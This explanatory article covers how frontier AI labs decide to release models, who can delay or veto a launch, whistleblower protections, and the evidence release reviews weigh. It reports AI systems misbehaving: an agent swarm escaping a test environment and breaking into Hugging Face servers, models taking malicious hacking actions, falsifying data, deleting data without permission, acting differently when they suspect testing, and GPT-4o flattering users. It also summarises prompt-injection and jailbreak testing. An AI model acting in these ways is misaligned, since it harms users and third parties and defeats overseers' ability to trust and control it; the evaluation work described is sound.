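# How frontier AI labs decide to release a model, and who can stop a launch

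## What a release decision is and who takes part

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. When a company finishes training one, it has a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. It must then decide whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it under limits. This choice is called the release decision, or go/no-go decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says a developer's protocol for the decision should cover whether to release the model, how, and under what conditions.

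Companies decide whether to release a model largely under rules they wrote themselves. The main document is the safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and decisions they require. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as real help with making a biological weapon. A company whose model reaches a threshold must add stronger safeguards or stop. In an earlier edition of *Common Elements*, METR (2025) listed conditions for halting a launch among the usual components of these policies, along with the thresholds, protection of the model weights against theft, and measures against misuse.

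OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes a model that the company had concluded met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards around Astra but did not bar its release.

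A company applies its framework through release gates (checks a model must pass before release) and launch blockers (findings that stop a launch until the company resolves them). The public sees the result mainly in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

### Choosing the version to ship

A model first learns from text and other data in a long training phase, and later rounds of training shape it into an assistant. Training has no single end point, and developers save copies of the model along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, which differ in ability and behaviour. Research staff and product managers normally choose the release candidate from these copies together. The researchers know how each copy turned out, and the product managers know what customers want and what it costs to serve them.

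A test result describes only the snapshot of the model that was tested, so finished tests can become outdated if the lab changes its release candidate late. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, Anthropic reported that it evaluates several snapshots and bases its final judgment on the release candidates and on trends it saw during training. It also tested a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows more clearly what the underlying model can do. Outside testers may be at a disadvantage because the version they get can differ meaningfully from the public one, as miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which launched on May 13, 2024, outside testers started in early March on snapshots whose training and safeguards were at various stages of completion.

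### Tests and safeguards

Testers look for dangerous abilities and, separately, for holes in the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one way to test for dangerous abilities, starting with automated tests that each have a cutoff score set in advance. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a capability threshold. A high score does not prove that it has, so OpenAI then gathers slower and more expensive evidence: red-teaming (in which experts try to get harmful help from the model), consultations, and third-party evaluations. OpenAI judges all the evidence together. It treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better tools may later reveal more, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out.

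Several kinds of staff share this work. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its preparedness team forecasts and measures severe risks, its research teams work on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend), and its platform safety teams write the usage policies and enforce them after launch. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team works with outside experts to probe the topics the company's usage policy covers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, because developers have reasons to want a good result.

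While the tests run, engineers build the safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), and decide which customers may use the riskier functions. Security staff protect the weights from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the classifiers. They encrypt the weights, log access and require more than one person to approve it. If a test result is bad, the engineers go back to work and the tests start over, a cycle that can repeat until close to the launch date.

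### The written case and the decision

Someone then has to put the evidence into a form that busy executives can use. OpenAI prepares one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and reviewers use both to assess the remaining risk. Its governance framework adds a written justification for accepting that risk. The justification includes the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, which helps the people who monitor the model after launch know what to watch for.

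Lawyers and compliance staff check whether the case for release complies with the law. OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The European rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead in a report on the model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Policy staff usually deal with governments, some of which test models themselves before release.

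The system card draws on the same material but is written for a different reader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers severe risks under the company's safety framework, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment, the model's possible welfare, and ordinary capabilities. Readers learn a good deal about the model from such a card, but less about who argued for what.

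The case goes to a reviewing group or officer, who recommends a course of action to whoever makes the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and company leadership decides under the board's oversight, as OpenAI (2024) described it. At Anthropic, the analysis goes to a Responsible Scaling Officer. Another developer has a governance board of four people, its top lawyer, its head of technology risk and two officials in charge of responsible AI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies. Within a company's management, the chief executive usually makes the final decision. The board of directors oversees the people who examined the model but seldom examines it directly.

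### Launch and monitoring

On launch day the product and engineering teams open access, all at once or in steps. Safety work continues after launch because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI monitors deployed models with classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. It may also hear of a problem from employees, users, a regulator or the press.

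Staff can revisit the original judgment in light of what they learn at this stage. For models under the European rules, OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model if it has reason to think the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident or after further training has changed what the model can do. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. These commitments require OpenAI to reassess the risk, but do not by themselves require it to take a model off the market.

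### Four powers over a launch

When people say a team "signs off" on a model in a launch review, they could mean any of four powers. Much of the confusion about who can stop a launch comes from mixing up these powers.

Advisers give their view to the person who decides, but their advice is not binding. The decider can read a recommendation against launch, disagree with it and launch anyway.

Delaying a launch means holding it up temporarily. A rule may grant this power explicitly, but some teams also have it because of the work they do. If a test is a release gate, the launch has to wait until the team running the test finishes or somebody senior waives the gate.

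A person or group has a veto if a launch cannot go ahead while they object. If every launch needs the chief executive's approval, the chief executive has a veto. If a launch needs approval from two officials, each of them has a veto. A safety team that the chief executive can overrule does not have a veto, even if no chief executive has ever overruled it.

Reversing a release decision means undoing it after it has been made. A board might overturn the chief executive's approval the day before launch, or executives might withdraw a model that customers are already using. The effect of a reversal depends on how the model was released. If it runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off, though this will anger some customers. Once the public has downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them.

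Job descriptions often don't make clear which power a person has. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's listing for a head of preparedness made the holder responsible for determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its deployment. That sounds like at least a power to delay, but SiliconANGLE also wrote that the work "feeds directly into" release decisions, which sounds like an advisory role.

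Written rules also depend on the people who apply them. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Someone has to judge that the risk is too high, so the strength of this veto depends on that person's independence. A framework can set firm conditions for release but be vague about who is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the policy with the four-member governance board 75% for its go/no-go protocols and 90% for having a risk committee of managers, but 0% for naming an owner for each major risk.

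The company can also change the rules, so whoever can amend a safety framework has some power over every launch blocker in it. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision may well make the rules stricter, and OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards alongside this one.

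### Answers between yes and no

A reviewer who finds the case weak can ask for more tests or better safeguards, which is probably the most common outcome short of approval. The company can also narrow the release. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, has separate checklists of precautions for closed development, restricted release and open release.

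A restricted release limits who can use a model or which of its capabilities they can use. A lab can release one model both ways at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on the same model. Fable is for everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and qualify. The decision was more about which safeguards each group of users would get than about the model itself.

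Anthropic restricted the earlier Claude Mythos Preview further, giving it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, an ability that would also have helped attackers. Anthropic said its safety framework did not require this restriction, and it had judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. So a framework sets a minimum, and a company may hold a model back for other reasons.

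### Internal deployment

A company can also deploy a model internally, for use by its own staff and systems, with or without a public release. Internal deployment usually begins well before any launch. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026, weeks before the system card appeared in April. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work, and that performed noticeably better than its predecessor on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

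Reviews that take place only before a public launch miss the harm a model can do earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such reviews to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the buyer. An AI model can do harm without a buyer, because thieves can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can damage the company's own systems while it works in them.

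The last of these worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, before it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. Though short, the review was a full release gate for use by the company's own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review process before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different precautions: sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse at scale for external deployment.

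Older rules are less clear on this point, partly because the word "deploy" is ambiguous. In most of the texts that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined, it could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. A company that reads the word narrowly can run a model among its own staff for months without any go/no-go decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* closes part of this gap. A model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

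OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) would move the decision earlier still. OpenAI argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards. The ideal document is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and offered early guidelines. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues found that decisions about internal use currently face limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose what internally deployed models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use, in system cards or in the private reports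 to authorities that new laws in California, New York and the European Union require.

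## How outsiders learn what happened inside

AI companies do not usually publish the minutes of launch reviews or internal memos arguing for a delay. Outsiders have to rely on documents and statements produced for other purposes, such as satisfying a regulator or winning a lawsuit. How far they can trust such a source depends a good deal on who made it public and why.

### What companies publish

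A safety framework, such as OpenAI's governance framework, shows outsiders what reviewers are supposed to do, but not whether they did it for a particular model. It is still useful as evidence because it provides a written rule to compare conduct with. For example, a former employee who complains that a launch skipped its safety review has a much stronger case if a company document required the review.

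System cards give more direct evidence about a release because they report the tests on a particular model, but the company chooses what to include. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published OpenAI's answers to a survey about its safety practices. OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI judges what is relevant. It also wrote that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Readers can check this against the testers' own reports, if the testers' contracts let them publish any.

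A post-mortem is a company's account of something that went wrong, such as the one OpenAI published after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Post-mortems can be frank about the release decision, because a company can hardly explain a bad launch without describing what its reviewers knew. But companies write them after failures the public noticed. If a lab skips a test and nothing bad happens, nobody outside asks for an explanation. The people who write post-mortems also know that customers, regulators and perhaps opposing lawyers will read them.

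### What comes out by other routes

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced sworn testimony about the company's launch reviews. Witnesses in court testify under oath and face questions from a hostile lawyer, so making things up is risky. The exhibits are often better evidence than the testimony, because people wrote those emails and messages at the time, before they knew how the dispute would turn out. But each side picks exhibits to win its case, and the legal question is rarely whether a model was safe to release, so an email that bears on a launch but helps neither side may never reach the public file.

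Leaked memos were also written at the time of the events, but a leaker usually passes on one document from a longer exchange. A memo objecting to a launch may have received a good reply that wasn't leaked. Readers seldom know who leaked a memo, so they can't correct for the leaker's motives, and guesses about the source are often wrong or disputed.

Press accounts based on anonymous sources have a similar problem. The reporter can judge the sources, but readers don't know who they are and have to trust the reporter. Three people who describe the same meeting may all have heard about it from a fourth. Press accounts can also suggest that one event caused another when they establish only that it happened first. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed the release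 of erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The report doesn't establish whether her opposition led to the firing.

Former employees who speak under their own names are more useful to outsiders, because others can question and contradict them. But they are not a representative sample. People who leave angry or worried are more likely to talk than people who thought the reviews went fine, and many who stay own shares in the company and have their own reasons for saying nothing. A public departure may also reveal little about a launch. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week in February 2026, some very publicly. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter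 with footnotes warning that "the world is in peril". The letter is evidence of how a well-placed person saw the situation, but an outsider could not use it to reconstruct a decision about whether to launch.

Reports from outside evaluators are probably the best public check on a company's claims about its tests, because the evaluators have examined the model themselves and have less to gain from a good result. But they see only what the company agrees to show them, usually for a limited time, and they often need its consent to publish details. They can report that a model did something dangerous in testing, but they may not know how the company's executives interpreted it.

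These sources overrepresent failures and disputes. A routine approval, in which the tests passed and nobody objected, leaves little public record beyond a system card. So outsiders may know of a handful of launches that skipped a review, but they can't tell whether the company skipped the review for one launch in five or one in two hundred.

### Checking one account against another

When two sources have opposing biases, their agreement can be much stronger evidence than either account alone. If a company acknowledges in its post-mortem that testers raised an alarm before launch, and a dismissed employee says the same, the testers probably did, because the company had a reason to leave it out. Agreement counts for less when both accounts rely on the same person or document.

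A framework's publication date shows which rule was in force when a company launched a model, and an email sent the day before launch is better evidence of what executives knew than an interview two years later. It also helps to separate what a witness saw from what the witness inferred. An engineer can know directly that a test was unfinished on launch day, but if she believes executives went ahead because of a rival's announcement, she is guessing at their motives, even if the guess is a good one.

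The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is an example of outsiders getting a second account in addition to the company's own. OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. METR had no stake in protecting OpenAI's reputation, but it depended on OpenAI for access to people and records. The incident and METR's work on it soon became part of a dispute over what OpenAI's staff may tell outsiders.

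### What keeps people quiet

Nearly every AI company employee signs a confidentiality agreement. These agreements have ordinary uses, such as protecting model designs and customers' data. A safety researcher's knowledge is often sensitive too, since describing a weak safeguard can help someone get around it. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by forbidding criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no secrets.

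In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms with no end date. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention that the agreement existed. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms from its exit papers and released former employees from them, except where OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage the employee. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the silence of someone who left before then. The next month a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to stop using such terms to block criticism about risk.

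Current employees may lose their jobs if they share information with outsiders. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two researchers who had worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relayed a report in The Information. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. How freely OpenAI's safety staff may consult outsiders was therefore already in question two years before the dismissals of October 2026.

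### What protects people who speak

Employees can raise a concern inside the company first. In April 2024, OpenAI opened an Integrity Line that takes anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and tells managers to pass serious matters up. It also recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called the policy the most comprehensive public commitment of its kind from a frontier AI company. When AIWI made the comparison, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

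A promise not to dismiss employees for raising concerns is limited because the company decides the reason for each dismissal. An employee who disputes that reason needs someone outside the company to hear the case.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates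 to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

The act also protects people who report that a developer has violated the act itself, and this protection may matter more for launch decisions. The act requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a safety researcher with good reason to think the company launched a model in breach of its own framework can report it without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. Someone who only thinks the launch was rushed, though within the rules, has much weaker protection.

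The act protects only reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who wants to speak to METR depends mostly on the company's permission, and the scope of that permission was central to the October 2026 dispute.

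### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager.

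OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific findings.

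Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The three said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor, and said the article had hurt their work.

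OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she said that the IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. Korbak wrote on X that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR.

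The letter accepts that Korbak was in close contact with METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company and that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. The two sides mainly disagree about whether this broke rules that existed at the time. OpenAI called its policies clear, but the three wrote that in the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". To decide who is right, outsiders would need the policies as they stood that summer and the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

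Some of the claims are stronger than others. Korbak can testify directly to the reason OpenAI gave him, though without a document it is his word against the company's. Balesni's statement that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests is a claim about other people's motives, and the public evidence doesn't establish it. OpenAI's denial is no easier to check. An employer may have good reasons to withhold the details of a dismissal, such as the privacy of the people involved or the prospect of a lawsuit, but outsiders then have to take its account on trust.

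### What evaluators can now learn

The dismissals could affect evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Its remaining staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they cannot rule out that Korbak lost his job for being too open with METR. A careful employee will say less to METR or ask for permission first. This matters for releases because OpenAI says outside assessments help inform its deployment decisions. Korbak and colleagues asked the company for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

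They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or to narrow what auditors can see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

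The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Nothing public shows that the dismissals led to these terms. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take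 back quietly.

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the conditions of its work essential. That right lets readers see roughly where information is missing.

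Delayed publication can also limit what the public learns. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September that include time to fix findings before publication. The delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the public may not read about a problem until after the model has launched.

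Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves the assessors and decides on their requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, so its public report would not reveal a decision to keep one in-house. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

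## The evidence a release review considers

The company's own staff produce most of the evidence that reviewers read before a launch, and outside assessors supply only a small part. Each type of evidence reveals some problems but not others.

### Types of evidence

Automated evaluations are the cheapest evidence to collect. A program gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers, often with the help of another model. Some evaluations measure ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding, while others measure how often the model gives a harmful answer. Safety scores are easy to misread because developers deliberately fill the tests with hard cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests based on conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so an error rate of 5% would not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The scores are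 more useful for comparing a new model with the previous one.

Expert attackers, both people and programs, look for ways around the model's refusals. Some of OpenAI's automated attackers adjust their approach after each answer, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. The number matters because even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra that placed malicious instructions in material the model reads while it works. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

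Outside testers are useful partly because they think of different tests. OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking problems and put the answer on a nearby server that the model had no permission to attack. Astra never attacked the server, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt in 55.4% of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute simulated hacking problems in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into an outside software project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behaviour arose because Astra suspected it was in a simulation. Even so, a reviewer who saw only OpenAI's result would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

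Companies also run A/B tests, in which a small share of real users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and habits with those of everyone else. This can reveal problems that testers didn't think of, but only if users notice and dislike them. OpenAI has an alternative that doesn't expose users to the new model. It had Astra redo, in a simulated workspace, the final step of 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding work differs from what the public does with the model.

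Testers evaluate safeguards by turning them off one layer at a time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biosecurity tests on several variants of one model. One variant had its classifiers turned off, another also lacked its trained refusals, and others had the full safeguards that customers would get. In a test about evading screening, the fully protected variants refused every request, but an early variant with its classifiers off rarely refused. Testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness in the model itself, because the classifiers masked it.

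SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers, and released the model on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse after its own tests showed that they had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help.

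### Which version the testers had

A released product includes the model's weights, safeguards, tools, a limit on how long the model may reason, and a system message, which is a set of standing instructions the company adds to each conversation. Changing any of these can change a test result.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) describes several scores in the GPT-6 Astra announcement that depended on how the model was run. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with an especially powerful set of tools, and 63% with the standard set. Both scores are correct, but a reviewer who is worried about dangerous abilities should want the highest score anyone can get from the model, while a customer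 needs the score for the product on sale.

The version of the model tested also varies from tester to tester. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave outside testers the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, according to METR (2026). Apollo Research had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days.

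If the company then ships a different version from the one tested, reviewers can ask for the tests to be rerun or accept an argument that the old results still apply. *Scope of testing*, a page from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, makes such an argument. OpenAI had improved how well the model followed instructions and formats between a near-final checkpoint and the release. The base model was the same, and OpenAI judged that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied. This is fairly convincing for dangerous knowledge, since a little extra training in following instructions is unlikely to teach a model virology, but much less so for behaviour, which a small amount of further training can change a lot.

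A lab can set up a test wrongly, as OpenAI did with Astra's health evaluation. It corrected the scores on September 22, 2026, 19 days after launch. People may also dispute whether a company tested the right model. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

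### What a clean test result can rule out

If a model passes all n tests, its true failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives a limit on how high it could plausibly be.

Call the failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) derives it the same way. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, testers would get a clean result less than one time in twenty.

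If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 3,000 clean tests, it could be as high as about 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, those rates would mean up to 10,000 and 1,000 failures a day, respectively. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean tests. The actual number of failures could be far lower, or zero.

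The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The tests are independent. If testers reword one prompt 300 times, they learn little more than they would from the original prompt.
- The tests resemble the uses. If only one use in a thousand is the sort of request that the testers tried, the limits fall to 10 failures a day and one a day.
- The company ships the version it tested, and the grading detects every failure.
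- The model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

Recent models make the last assumption doubtful. Apollo found that in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that the model might be in a test. Attackers also break the assumptions, because they look for weak points and reuse whatever works.

Apollo's results show why the number of runs matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When Apollo added an explanation of the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be 0.015%. Because Astra often suspected it was being tested and the testing period was short, Apollo did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about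 the model's alignment.

The rule of three also ignores anything reviewers knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) discusses how to account for such knowledge. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same task, which is a good reason to be suspicious of a clean result from its successor.

If nobody has tested for a problem, n is zero and the rule gives no limit. In April 2025, OpenAI had not tested for flattery.

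### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI periodically updated the model to improve its personality and helpfulness. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions, chose the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users liked the answers from a version called HH best and were more likely to come back to it each day.

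Before launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked with HH at length in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good automated results and a successful user trial against the impressions of some expert testers. It chose to launch "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", as it wrote a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

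The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with them too much. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could do harm. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system message to reduce the problem. It began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28 and finished about 24 hours later.

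OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together the changes probably weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the update had also launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If so, part of the problem came from the system message rather than the model's weights.

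The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in the trial. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the decision-makers may have received a vaguer warning than the team could have given them.

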